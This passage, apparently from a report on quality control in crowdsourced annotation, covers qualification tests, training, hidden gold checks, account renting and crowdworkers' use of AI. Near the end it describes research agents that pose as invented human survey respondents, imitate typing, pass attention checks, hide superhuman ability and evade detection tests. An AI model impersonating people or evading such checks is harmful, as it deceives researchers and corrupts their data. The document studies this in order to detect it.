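Pang and colleagues admitted 45 of 148 candidates, or 30%. Wang and Song (2024), in *MARS*, were much more selective. They needed people to judge whether imagined events and their consequences were plausible, and split the work into three tasks with separate tests. The tests had three rounds each and mixed easy and hard questions that the authors had answered themselves. Candidates had to score at least 80% on at least 20 questions. The authors chose 36 of 481 candidates for the first task, 24 of 377 for the second and 32 of 409 for the third, about 7% overall. Those who passed then had to explain in writing their answers to some complex questions,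 and the authors disqualified anyone whose explanations showed poor understanding. Marking the explanations is laborious, but it identifies people who chose the right answer for a bad reason.

A selection rate of 7% doesn't show that *MARS* ended up with better workers. Even if candidates had to pass all three 20-question rounds, someone who is right 90% of the time would get through 88% of the time. So the low rate suggests either that few candidates were that good or that many of them disagreed with the authors about what is plausible.

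Pass rates vary widely across studies. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) tested the background knowledge of people applying to judge video talks about research papers and admitted more than two-thirds of them.

| Study | Main requirement | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeTutors*, crowdworkers only | About 8 of 10 items | 24 of 33 (73%) |
| *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* | 7 of 10 knowledge questions | 24 of 35 (69%) |
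| *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code* | Manual review of 10 samples | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Pang and colleagues | One miss on the clear questions, plus spotting ambiguity | 45 of 148 (30%) |
| *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* | Correlation with experts on 20 samples | 167 of 787 (21%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, test only | At most one mistake in 18 judgements | 26 of 200 (13%) |
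| Wang and Song | 80% on at least 20 questions, three rounds | 92 of 1,267 (7%) |

The rates are not a ranking of quality, because the applicants, pay and difficulty all differ. Some may also partly reflect when recruitment stopped. *SafeTutors* admitted exactly eight crowdworkers in each of three subjects, which looks as if the team kept testing until it had eight. Outsiders also often lack the instructions needed to judge how hard a test was. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported releasing their guidelines for only 34% of annotation tasks.

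Workers' later performance is better evidence. In *MARS*, postgraduate students checked samples of the finished labels and agreed with about 94%. Each label was the majority vote of five workers, so this figure overstates individual accuracy. Individual workers on *QuALITY* matched the final answer 91% of the time, but Pang and colleagues had to remove 11 of the 45 who had passed because their accuracy was low during the project.

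### Announcing a test without giving one

Krause, Hall and Caton examined whether a qualification test is necessary in *Is Quality Control Pointless?* They recruited 269 people through CrowdFlower, a crowd platform, to rate how similar two words were, answer questions or translate sentences. One group worked without any quality control. A second group saw a task description that prominently announced an introductory quiz, but they were never given one. A third took a real quiz with a pass mark of 80%, and two more groups took the quiz and then received feedback on their work from software or a person. Two judges, who didn't know which group an answer came from, rated its quality from 0 to 1.

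The average was 0.63 without quality control, 0.80 with the fake quiz and 0.79 with the real quiz. Adding feedback made no significant difference. Without quality control, 42% of workers averaged below 0.6, compared with 5% in the other groups combined. Krause and colleagues conclude that weak workers know they are likely to do poorly and avoid jobs that mention a test.

Each combination of task and method had only 16 to 20 people, but pooling the three tasks makes the main result fairly solid. A real quiz is unlikely to have been much better than the fake one. The explanation is less certain, since average quality would also rise if the same people stayed and took more care because they expected someone to check.

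The prospect of a test did not keep weak candidates away in the other studies either. Zhang and colleagues openly labelled their task as a qualification task and still got 62 people who failed the attention check. More than two-thirds of the candidates for *QuALITY* also failed. One likely reason is that both teams paid people just for taking the test, so even weak candidates could earn something by trying. Pang and colleagues made half the payment depend on passing, which seems a reasonable compromise between paying people fairly and deterring weak candidates.

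Deterrence also works best on people who know they won't do good work, because someone who tries hard but misunderstands the task has no reason to stay away. In Krause and colleagues' experiment, translations averaged only 0.72 with the fake quiz and 0.74 with the real one, well below the scores for comparing words. Krause and colleagues also expect the bluff to stop working soon, because workers will quickly notice that nobody is giving the test.

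### What a test misses

A short test doesn't show whether people will keep working. Zhang and colleagues lost more than half of their 26 successful candidates during one further hour of work. For *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), 711 people started work on Figure Eight (formerly CrowdFlower). Of these, 555 passed a ten-item test and the later quality checks, but only about half of those who started completed all five pages. Most reasons for leaving, such as boredom and better-paid work elsewhere, have nothing to do with ability. A client that needs 30 hours from each person should invite extra people.

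Honesty is harder to test. One of Zhang and colleagues' silver workers passed both stages while rating most summaries in less time than it takes to read the article. Excluding this worker raised the group's agreement from 0.40 to 0.45. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* required candidates to acknowledge an instruction to rely only on their own knowledge, but this works only with people who are already honest. Candidates may also get the answers from each other or from an AI model.

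Rare cases seldom turn up in a short test. The client can add them deliberately, but only the ones it has thought of. The test also needs more than one or two, because a candidate who recognises a danger only half the time still has a 25% chance of recognising both dangers in a test that has two.

Finally, a test rewards agreement with the client, even where the client is wrong. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, needed people to decide whether news articles supported the sentences in a summary. The authors annotated three sets of articles and summaries themselves, tested workers on one set in each of three rounds, and excluded those who didn't agree with them closely enough. The 16 who remained later agreed fairly well with each other, with alphas between 0.60 and 0.69. Some of that agreement may come from the selection. If the authors had a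 mistaken idea of what counts as support, their test would have favoured workers who shared it over workers who judged support correctly. Hidden checks during the job would not expose the mistake if the same people wrote the answers to those checks. A client can reduce this risk by asking an outside expert to take the test without seeing the key, and treating every disagreement as a possible error in the key.

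## Training, supervised first tasks and continuing checks

A worker who passes a qualification test may still do the job badly, because the test left something out or because she stops trying after she qualifies. Clients reduce this risk by training her, reviewing her first tasks and then checking a small share of her later work.

### Worked examples and practice

Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, found that letting people practise and then showing them the right answer worked surprisingly badly. They gave Mechanical Turk workers puzzles that took several web searches to solve. Almost 1,900 people started, and the researchers assigned them in rotation to five groups. Four groups trained on two puzzles before all five groups did the same five test puzzles.

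| Training | Test answers correct | Training cost per worker | Finished all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | $0 | 38% |
| Solving two puzzles | 54% | $2.43 | 19% |
| Solving two puzzles, then seeing an expert's solutions | 51% | $2.44 | 19% |
| Reading an expert's solutions | 61% | $0.20 | 39% |
| Checking other workers' solutions | 55% | $1.00 | 29% |

Reading two worked examples raised accuracy by 13 percentage points and cost 20 cents per worker. Among workers who finished all five test puzzles, the gain was 0.42 standard deviations, fairly large for a few minutes of reading.

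Doroudi and colleagues suspect that people who had already tried a puzzle looked for their own mistake in the expert's solution and skimmed the rest. These workers became less likely to submit a halfway answer, a common error, but they may not have learned new ways to search. Their 51% may even be inflated, since only about a quarter of the people in the two practice groups reached a test puzzle, and they were probably unusually persistent. Dropout is less of a problem for the comparison between worked examples and no training, because about half of each group reached a test puzzle.

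Worked examples need an expert to write them. In a second experiment, the team replaced the expert's solutions with other workers', giving each trainee a short one to check and then a long one. These trainees did about as well as those who read the expert's. In the first experiment, trainees had learned more from longer solutions, perhaps because those showed more of the method. Oddly, it didn't seem to matter whether the solutions had reached the right answer, but it would be rash to rely on this for a job where a wrong method could hurt someone.

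Workers have less to learn on simple tasks. Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase (2015), in *Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, tested training with 1,200 workers on four kinds of short task. Some workers trained before they started, while others received training only when they got a question with a known answer wrong. Trained workers performed up to 5% better and took up to 41% less time than untrained workers, though the typical gain was smaller. The training also drove away some malicious workers, which would raise average performance even if nobody learned anything.

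Workers' opinions are a poor guide to whether training works. *Exploring the Effects of Goal Setting When Training for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, by Rechkemmer and Yin, reports a randomised experiment in which trainees received different goals. The goals changed how much trainees thought they had learned, but not how much they learned or how well they worked afterwards.

### Training that workers can't skip

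*Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu, Soderland and colleagues, 2016) introduces Gated Instruction, a procedure that requires workers to show that they understand the rules before they continue. Workers read a sentence about a person and a place and marked the relationship it stated, such as that the person was born or lived there. They were not allowed to guess, so if a sentence said only that someone worked in a city, marking the city as her home was a mistake, even if she probably lived there.

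A new worker began with a tutorial that explained each kind of connection and gave her practice sentences. The software flagged any mistake at once, and she had to correct it before going on. She then answered five gold questions, which the researchers had chosen because people who misunderstood the rules tended to miss them. She again saw explanations of her mistakes, but missing three or more disqualified her. If she passed, she could do up to ten paid batches of 20 questions, with five hidden checks in each of the second, fourth and eighth batches. To continue, she needed at least 80% on her last ten gold questions.

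Liu and colleagues compared the results with labels that an earlier project had bought for the same sentences. In a sample of 200, the share of marked connections that were correct rose from 50% to 77%, and the share of real connections that workers found rose from 70% to 78%. The earlier project had also used gold questions, two in every 15, and taken the majority vote of five workers, so gold questions alone can't explain the improvement.

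The tutorial is the most likely explanation for the increase from 50% to 77%, but this wasn't a controlled experiment. The two projects used different workers, screening rules and checks, and two of the researchers judged the sample themselves. The increase is still large enough that I expect much of it would remain in a stricter comparison.

Careful training can also pay for itself by reducing the need for several workers to label the same sentence. When Liu and colleagues trained a simple program on the labels, one label per sentence gave better results than a majority vote of three or more. Using single labels let them cover at least three times as many sentences for the same money.

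### Feedback on the first real tasks

Real work often lacks the clear answers of practice sentences, so new workers also do supervised tasks and get feedback on them. Shadowing and assisted practice serve a similar purpose for people who assist driverless vehicles.

In May 2011, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues tested feedback on people who each had to write six reviews of products they owned (*Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*). One group got no feedback. The second assessed its own reviews with a checklist, which included points such as whether the review compared the product to others. A researcher assessed the third group's reviews with the same checklist and could add comments. The researcher rated every review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from.

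The average rating was 5.69 without feedback, 6.01 with the researcher's feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. The self-assessment average was roughly half a standard deviation above the average without feedback. Ratings in the self-assessment group also rose by about a quarter of a point with each review, while those in the group without feedback stayed flat.

So a free checklist did at least as well as a reviewer who spent about 60 hours on the experiment. People revised more with the reviewer, changing 57% of their reviews compared with 25% under self-assessment. But so many people left that all these differences are hard to trust. The analysis included 49 of the 67 people who started without feedback, but only 20 of the 67 who assessed themselves. Dow and colleagues accept that weak writers may have quit when they realised they would have to assess their own work. Ratings of the same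 reviews by other crowdworkers showed no significant difference between the groups.

A checklist also can't replace the reviewer's judgement about whether someone is ready. Workers rated their own reviews 7.9 on average, while the researcher rated them 6.1.

It is also important to see how a new worker does without help. In *Working in Pairs* (2018), letting workers talk to each other improved their work together but had limited effect on their later work alone. If a supervisor answers questions throughout the first day, the trainee's results may reflect the supervisor's skill as much as the trainee's.

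The client can then reduce the reviews gradually. Suppose a reviewer checks a worker's first 20 tasks and every second one of the next 40, and finds mistakes in four of the 40 tasks checked. That is 90% accuracy, but the worker's true accuracy could be between 76% and 97%. For ordinary labelling, this is probably enough to let her work alone, as long as checks continue. Centific also reduced its reviews in stages, but for the whole project at once. Reducing them separately for each worker makes more sense, because someone who joins in the third month needs as much supervision as someone who joined in the first.

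### Quiz mode and work mode

Hidden checks are cheaper than a reviewer because software can mark them. Appen's *Quality Management* describes a system in which the client writes a set of gold questions. A new worker starts in *quiz mode*, which contains only gold questions. If she passes, she moves to *work mode*, where each page has five to ten items, including one hidden check. If her accuracy on these checks falls below the client's minimum, the software removes her from the job, leaves out her answers and collects new ones from other workers.

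A worker who has seen all the gold questions can't submit any more work. This cap makes sense because someone who sees a question twice may remember the answer, but it means the client needs far more gold questions than the quiz requires. With 100 gold questions, ten of them in the quiz, a worker can complete 90 pages at one gold question per page. That is 810 paid items if each page has ten items, or 360 if it has five. For one person to do 5,000 paid items on pages of ten, the client needs about 566 gold questions.

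In Appen's newer software, the client can lift the cap so that people can keep working after the test questions run out. This avoids losing good workers halfway through a job, but their later work contains no new checks, and they may be getting bored by then.

The client must also decide whether to reveal the answers to gold questions. By default, the software shows the worker the correct answer and the reason for it after she answers a gold question, so she also learns from the check. If the client hides the answers, she never learns that it was a gold question. This makes it harder for workers to share the answers but removes the feedback.

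### Visible gold

Researchers call a gold question *visible gold* if the worker sees the right answer after submitting her own. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, an Amazon team compared visible gold with other standard ways to improve quality. Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around the faces in 140 photographs, which had one to 14 faces each. All the workers had already qualified for this kind of task.

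The team scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect box scored 100 and a missed face scored 0.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard task with two fixed prices and no feedback | 73.7 |
| Pay proportional to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low basic pay, with a bonus for each correct box | 59.5 |
| Images divided into smaller tasks, two versions | 67.5 and 71.7 |
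| Several workers adding to the same image in turn | 55.6 |
| Visible gold, about one image in five | 75.5 |

Only visible gold beat the standard task. Some of the alternatives may have failed because of how the team set them up. For example, the bonus version advertised a very low guaranteed payment, and workers may not have trusted a stranger to pay the rest.

The gain from visible gold was only 1.8 points. The team reports it as statistically significant, but the test treated each submitted image as an independent observation, although only 24 people did all the work for the standard task. A few especially good or bad workers could have caused a difference of this size.

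The researchers then compared putting all the gold questions at the start with spreading them out. Average quality was almost the same, but with checks only at the start, quality fell as people did more images, while with continuing checks it held steady. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that workers who started well stayed accurate, though their jobs ended after ten batches and those workers knew that checks were continuing. Stopping the checks during a long job therefore seems unwise.

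One schedule placed gold questions, which have known answers, at the first, second, third, fifth, eighth and 13th images and so on, and later settled at one in every 20 images. A worker who did 100 images saw about 11 gold questions instead of 20, with no loss of quality.

The best version, which scored 79.3, used the same schedule, displayed each worker's current accuracy at the top of the screen and paid bonuses for high scores. Anyone who failed a check got another one immediately, and the software could block people who failed three in a row. The 5.6-point gain over the standard task is more convincing than the original 1.8, but it combines the effects of better work and the removal of weak workers, which the study can't separate.

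### Deciding when a worker has slipped

Everyone misses a gold question sometimes, so the client needs a rule for how many misses are too many. In a *sequential test*, the client adds up the evidence after each of these hidden checks and stops once it is strong enough to decide.

Suppose the client wants to distinguish a worker who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time, and accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. The client starts by assuming that the worker is equally likely to be either. The weaker type makes mistakes three times as often, so each mistake triples the odds that the worker is the weaker type. Each correct answer multiplies those odds by 7/9. The client removes the worker if the odds reach 19 to 1 and clears her if they fall to 1 to 19. Three mistakes in the first four checks are enough to remove her, and 12 correct answers in a row are enough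 to clear her.

Logarithms make it easier to estimate how long this takes, because they turn the multiplication into addition. The log odds must move by ln 19, or 2.94. With the weaker worker, an average check moves them by 0.3 × ln 3 − 0.7 × ln(9/7), or 0.154. Because the test wrongly clears 5% of weaker workers, the average net move is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.154 gives about 17 checks. If one task in ten is a hidden check, the weaker worker will have done about 170 tasks by then and got about 50 wrong.

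This standard formula slightly underestimates the average number of checks needed, because each mistake moves the odds in a big jump that often carries them well past 19. Allowing for this raises the average to about 20 checks. Luck makes a bigger difference, since the test catches about half of the weaker workers within 15 checks but leaves roughly one in ten still working after 40.

A client that wants to keep checking has to restart the test each time it clears someone, and in each round a good worker could be removed through bad luck. A worker who is right 90% of the time has about a 3% chance of removal per round. Even if her accuracy stays the same, her chance of having been removed after ten rounds, or around 2,500 tasks, is more than a quarter.

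A lifetime average reacts too slowly when a worker's accuracy drops. Someone who answered 95 of her first 100 gold questions correctly and then starts guessing on yes-or-no questions will need about 50 more to fall below 80%. The Gated Instruction rule, which counts only the last ten gold questions, would usually flag her within ten.

But with only ten questions, a good worker can fail by chance. If the five screening questions count and the software checks the score after each later set of five, someone who is right 90% of the time has a 16% chance of being removed before the job ends. The rule removes about 88% of workers who are right 70% of the time. I would treat a low recent score as a reason to look more closely, and require more evidence before removing anyone.

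### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Gold questions are expensive to write, and some clients can't write enough of them. If several people label each item, the client can estimate their accuracy from the pattern of agreement instead. The classic method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene and works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each worker's labels with the provisional answers. For each category, record how often she chose the right label and how often she chose each wrong one.
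3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to workers who seem reliable. Each answer is now a probability, such as an 89% chance that a photo contains a face.
4. Use these probabilities to estimate each worker's reliability again, and repeat until the numbers hardly change.

A reliable worker can then outvote two unreliable ones. Suppose one worker is right 95% of the time and says yes, while two others are right 60% of the time and say no. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the first worker's answer makes the odds 19 to 1 in favour of yes. Each of the other two answers divides those odds by 1.5, which leaves them at more than 8 to 1.

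The method depends on workers making their mistakes independently. If most of them make the same error, it counts that error as correct and lowers the scores of workers who got the item right. Zhang and colleagues used a related program, MACE, to pick out workers who agreed with each other, but those workers' ratings hardly matched the experts'. Liu and colleagues suggest using the Dawid-Skene method to produce new gold questions from workers' answers, which would help a client that is running out of them. Someone should check the new answers before they are used, because a common mistake could be recorded as the correct answer.

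The estimates also need enough overlap between workers. If only one person labels each item, there is nothing to compare.

### Combining test, live-check and speed scores

Platforms often want a single score for each worker. *Identifying Workers in a Crowdsourcing or Microtasking Platform Who Perform Low-Quality Work* (Freitas, Braga and Pontes, 2022), a US patent (11,436,548) owned by the data company DefinedCrowd, describes one way to calculate it. The test score is the share of qualification questions the worker got right. The live-check score is the share of gold questions the worker got right during the job, where these questions may make up 1% to 50% of the tasks. A weighted average of the two gives the "gold score". The speed score is the time the worker took divided by the expected time, capped at 1, so rushing lowers it but working slowly doesn't. A weighted average of the gold score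 and the speed score gives the overall score.

The patent doesn't specify how much the test and the live checks each count toward the gold score. If they count equally, someone who got 100% on the test and now gets 60% of live checks right still has a gold score of 80%, which hides the decline that live checks are supposed to reveal. It would be better to reduce the test's weight as evidence from real work accumulates.

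The speed score can be unfair to experts. Suppose it counts for 20% of the total. A worker with a gold score of 95% who finishes in half the expected time gets 0.86 overall. A worker with a gold score of 88% who takes the full time gets 0.90, despite making more than twice as many mistakes. Unusual speed is a good reason to check someone's work, but it shouldn't lower their score once checks show the work is accurate.

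Freitas and colleagues also propose recording clicks, typing and mouse movements to predict who will do bad work. The platform could then send the worker's case to a person for review or automatically suspend her work or pay. The patent includes no test of the predictions' accuracy. Someone who uses dictation software or a screen reader may have unusual typing and mouse movements, so automatic suspension on this basis seems hard to justify.

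### Removal, appeals and second chances

Even a fairly accurate rule can remove more good workers than weaker ones, because most people who have passed a test are good. Suppose 90 of 100 workers are right 90% of the time and the other ten are right 70% of the time. By the calculation above, the Gated Instruction rule would remove about 15 of the 90 good workers and nine of the ten weaker ones.

A second test would correct most of these mistakes. If the client first gave all 24 people the 30-item test described earlier, which 93% of good workers and 8% of weaker ones pass, it would remove about one good worker and eight weaker ones. At a minute per item and $12 an hour, the test would cost a little over $140, which is cheap compared with recruiting and training 14 replacements.

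Before retesting a worker, it helps to know what kind of mistakes she makes. In a job where 60% of texts are neutral, 20% positive and 20% negative, one worker might click "neutral" every time, while another labels every positive and negative text correctly but calls two-thirds of the neutral ones positive. Both would be right 60% of the time. The first worker's answers contain no information, but the second has misunderstood one category and may need only a short explanation. The tables from the Dawid-Skene method or from gold questions show the difference.

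Checks can't always distinguish an honest worker from a cheat, because an honest person who finds the task very hard may give answers that look random. Retraining helps here, since it gives someone who is trying a chance to improve. The client loses little by offering it once, as long as the worker does no unsupervised work in the meantime.

*Prototype tasks* (2017) argues that clients cause some bad work by publishing unclear tasks that confuse even earnest workers. In a field experiment, workers tried a few sample tasks and commented on them before the client published the rest. Tasks revised after this feedback produced better work than the originals. If many previously reliable workers start failing at once, the client should check the instructions and the answer key before removing anyone.

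Workers can help find these errors if they have a way to appeal. Appen's software lets them contest a gold question and give a reason, and shows the client how many people missed or contested each one. But workers can contest a question only if they know it was a check. The Amazon team makes this argument for visible gold, since workers who see the official answer can report that it is wrong. A client that hides its answers to prevent cheating should therefore have someone review the questions that good workers often miss. It should also tell a worker which answers led to her removal, even if it then can't reuse those questions.

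Finally, the client must decide what to do with the work a worker submitted before she failed the checks. Appen's original system discarded all of it, which is simple but wasteful if she did 600 tasks well before her accuracy fell. The client can instead review a sample of the work she has submitted since her last run of good checks. If the early part of the sample is sound, the client can keep the work from that period and replace only what came later.

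## Shared answers, borrowed accounts and work done by AI

Tests and hidden checks measure how well an account performs, but they don't show who or what produced the answers. The owner may be pooling information with other workers, letting someone else log in, or passing the questions to an AI model. Any of these can produce good scores, so the client has to look for other signs of them.

### How workers can recognise gold questions

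Gold questions work only if workers can't tell them from ordinary tasks. In *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018), Checco, Bates and Demartini pointed out that workers can identify them by how often they repeat. A client has few gold questions and shows each one to many workers, while an ordinary task goes to only a few. One worker never sees the same gold question twice, so she can't detect the repetition alone. But if many workers use shared software to count how often each question appears among them, they can soon pick out the gold questions.

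The same researchers' longer paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), gives the example of a job with 2,000 ordinary tasks and 100 gold questions. Each worker takes a ten-question quiz and then gets pages of ten items, one of them gold. After 50 workers have done the quiz and one page, each gold question has appeared between five and six times on average, while most ordinary tasks haven't appeared.

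The team used records from two real jobs about political texts to simulate the attack. The simulated workers spent time only on questions that the software flagged as gold, and guessed the answers to any gold questions it missed. On average, they stayed above the 70% accuracy that the platform required. In some versions of the first job, they needed only a fifth of the original time because they ignored about eight questions in ten. In the second job, they saved about half the time. A client would have received mostly worthless answers despite the acceptable scores. But these figures assume that every worker takes part, and the researchers estimate that if only one in ten did, the time saved would be negligible.

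Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones when Checco and colleagues had 244 people sort customer reviews by whether they mentioned a problem with size or fit. Some workers had software that flagged every gold question correctly. They spent longer on the flagged questions but did no worse on the others, and their average accuracy per page was 87%, compared with 79% for workers without the software. This is only mildly reassuring, because the client supplied the software and told workers about it, and people who join a secret scheme to save time would probably use it differently. The researchers left open whether workers would adopt such a tool at all.

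### What it costs to hide them better

Writing more gold questions, so that each appears less often, is only a partial defence. When gold questions rose from 4.4% to 12.4% of the first job's questions, the simulated workers saved less time but stayed above the required accuracy. Checco and colleagues estimate that this increase would add 54% to the cost of the crowd work. Always choosing the gold question that workers had seen least made no significant difference.

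Software can also generate new gold questions, but they have to differ from one another as much as ordinary tasks do, which takes careful design. If the client only changes the numbers in an arithmetic problem, the workers' software can recognise the versions as near-copies and count them together.

Response times may expose a worker who spends a minute on each gold question and two seconds on everything else. But timing checks also flag honest people who work fast, and colluders can hide the difference by working on several tasks at once. Comparing answers between workers helps if the colluders guess at random on ordinary tasks, but they could agree to always pick the first option so that their answers match.

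It seems better to review a few ordinary answers after the worker has submitted them. Workers can't recognise the questions that will be checked, because the client hasn't chosen them yet. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 yes-or-no answers and requires 16 to be right. Someone who is right 90% of the time passes 96% of the time, while someone who guesses passes less than 1% of the time. Reviewing takes time, so it makes sense to start with workers whose scores on gold questions are much higher than their rate of agreement with colleagues.

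### Accounts for sale and rent

Pay for the same annotation work can differ greatly between countries, which makes an American or European account valuable to someone elsewhere. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as a Spanish resident in a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for the resident's personal details so that he could open an account with Outlier, an AI training company owned by Scale AI. He claimed to get ten such accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so they didn't find out whether the account would have passed.

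They also paid $100 for an account and got nothing. In another experiment, they posed as an account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Several people in Kenya replied. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%, and another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts for AI training work, about 40 of which Facebook removed. It is hard to say how many accounts change hands, because sellers and job-seekers in these groups have reasons to exaggerate and some are clearly swindlers. The trade is probably larger in driving and delivery. Tech Transparency Project's *For Sale on Facebook* found 80 groups, with more than 800,000 members in total, that traded accounts for Uber, DoorDash and similar apps. According to Fortune (2025),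 one listing had a price as low as $65. Passengers may therefore get a driver nobody has screened, and a company that hires remote robot operators could also end up with unscreened workers.

When a worker uses a borrowed account, the client doesn't know who has seen its confidential material, whether the worker holds the required licence, or whose opinions it is collecting. The work may still be good, as the person doing the tasks may be a good mathematician who also passed the test, while the owner supplied only a passport. The worker is also in a weak position, because the platform pays the owner.

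### Identity checks and honest workers

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work and that it also monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. The monitoring matters because an account's owner can pass the identity check and then give someone else the password. That person may work at different hours, type at a different rhythm or make different mistakes.

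Internet addresses can show that one person controls several accounts. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific in the summer of 2025. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related addresses, while on Prolific none did. Related addresses are a reason to investigate, but honest workers may share a house or network. People who rent accounts can also hide their location by routing traffic through someone's home connection.

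These controls also harm some honest workers. The petition *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors* alleges that the company closed the accounts of hundreds of people who had followed its rules, gave them no warning, explanation or appeal, and kept the money they had earned. An outsider can't tell how many of them were honest, but a worker the software wrongly flags can't prove her identity if nobody will talk to her. According to Briefly, Scale AI also restricted users from some countries, which excludes honest applicants there along with fraudulent ones.

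A fairer procedure is to pause the account, tell the worker why and offer a short video call within a few days. The platform should still pay for work that passes review. A repeated face check at login is less trouble, but it proves only that the owner was present when the session started.

### How much crowd work AI does

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of AI use by crowdworkers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract and trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's summaries. It classified 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that the team found about the same share among 161 Prolific workers a few weeks later.

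More recent studies of surveys found much less AI use on Prolific. Xu and Malkin counted people who admitted using AI or who repeatedly pasted in outside text. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues looked for AI agents, programs that can operate a browser and complete a whole survey without help. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person. Some tests were useless because at least 16% of these people failed them. The team kept five tests that people rarely failed and agents often failed, and used them on seven platforms.

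| Study | Platform and task | Share suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, summaries, 2023 | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* | Prolific, summaries, 2023 | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, short survey, 2025 | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, short survey, 2025 | 84% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Prolific, survey, published 2026 | 6% |
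| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Mechanical Turk through CloudResearch, survey, published 2026 | 41% |

The estimates of AI use on Prolific, first a third and later 6%, don't establish that it fell, because the tasks were different. Summarising an abstract is tedious and ideal for AI, while a short survey about one's own opinions is neither. The last study also wasn't designed to catch people who used AI for only some of their answers. The gap between platforms is more convincing, because each of the two recent studies used the same survey and tests on both.

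Even on Prolific, some of the participants who failed may not have used AI. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. At that rate, about five of the 200 Prolific participants would have failed without using AI, and only 12 failed in total. These false positives matter more to regular workers, who face such tests repeatedly. If the risk were the same and independent each time, a worker who did 50 jobs without using AI would have a 70% chance of failing at least once.

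### A respondent that passes attention checks

Attention checks can't solve this problem, because AI is good at following instructions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini, a model now well behind the best. The program posed as people with invented ages, educations and incomes, stored its earlier answers and imitated human typing, including mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also declined nearly all the tasks that would have revealed superhuman ability, such as reciting the US Constitution.

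Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. The journal rejected their reply, and one of the five authors works for Prolific, but the distinction is important. Westwood didn't test whether the program could open or keep an account. Still, someone who buys or rents an established account also gets its identity and history, so the account trade weakens this protection.

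Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also tested an improved version of Westwood's instructions. Their five tests caught every agent that used these instructions without human help. The most effective test used typing records to catch people or programs whose text appeared too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. However, an expert who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey built an agent that passed the four tests it tried to evade. The agent took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run.

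Spending $6.23 to complete a survey that pays $1 would lose money, but at the $100 an hour that some platforms pay professionals, 22.5 minutes of work earns $37.50. Imitating the highest-paid workers would therefore be the most profitable. Clients can make imitation harder by changing their tests often and keeping them secret.

### Checking a model with the same model

Workers' use of AI does particular damage when their job is to check AI output. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the client has already used a second model to find 80 of the errors. A worker who independently catches half of the remaining 20 finds ten more, but one who pastes each answer into the second model and copies its verdict will probably find no new ones. Veselovsky and colleagues also point out that the client could have asked the model directly for less money.

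Using a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. The client can't judge this without knowing whether the worker used a model and, if so, which one.

Copied verdicts also mislead the client about its workers. If two of three checkers ask the same model and it misses an error, they outvote the checker who found it, and the Dawid-Skene method then lowers her score. Gold questions may not reveal the copying, since copiers will score well on any question the model can answer. To measure what workers add to the model's answers, the client needs gold questions that current models get wrong.

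### When AI help is legitimate

A worker can use AI without cheating. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. About half of those who answered the question thought AI help was sometimes acceptable, most often for correcting grammar. Others mentioned factual tasks, support for people working in a second language, and jobs where a person checks an AI draft. 12% said it was never acceptable.

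A sensible rule is that checkers may use AI to find evidence but not to judge answers. For example, a checker can ask a model which law covers early termination of a lease, then read the law and judge the answer herself. She should report which tool she used and cite what she read. Clients sometimes provide AI assistance openly, which at least lets them measure its effect.

Unclear rules are especially unfair when penalties rest on weak evidence. Of the 44 surveyed researchers who had noticed AI use, 64% had relied on an AI-like writing style as a sign of it, and 64% on unusually fast work. Thirty-nine percent had rejected submissions, and 39% had blocked workers. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took longer than others (a median of ten minutes versus six), though this difference could be due to chance. A polished style may only mean that a worker asked a model to correct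 her English.

### Records, supervision and live questions

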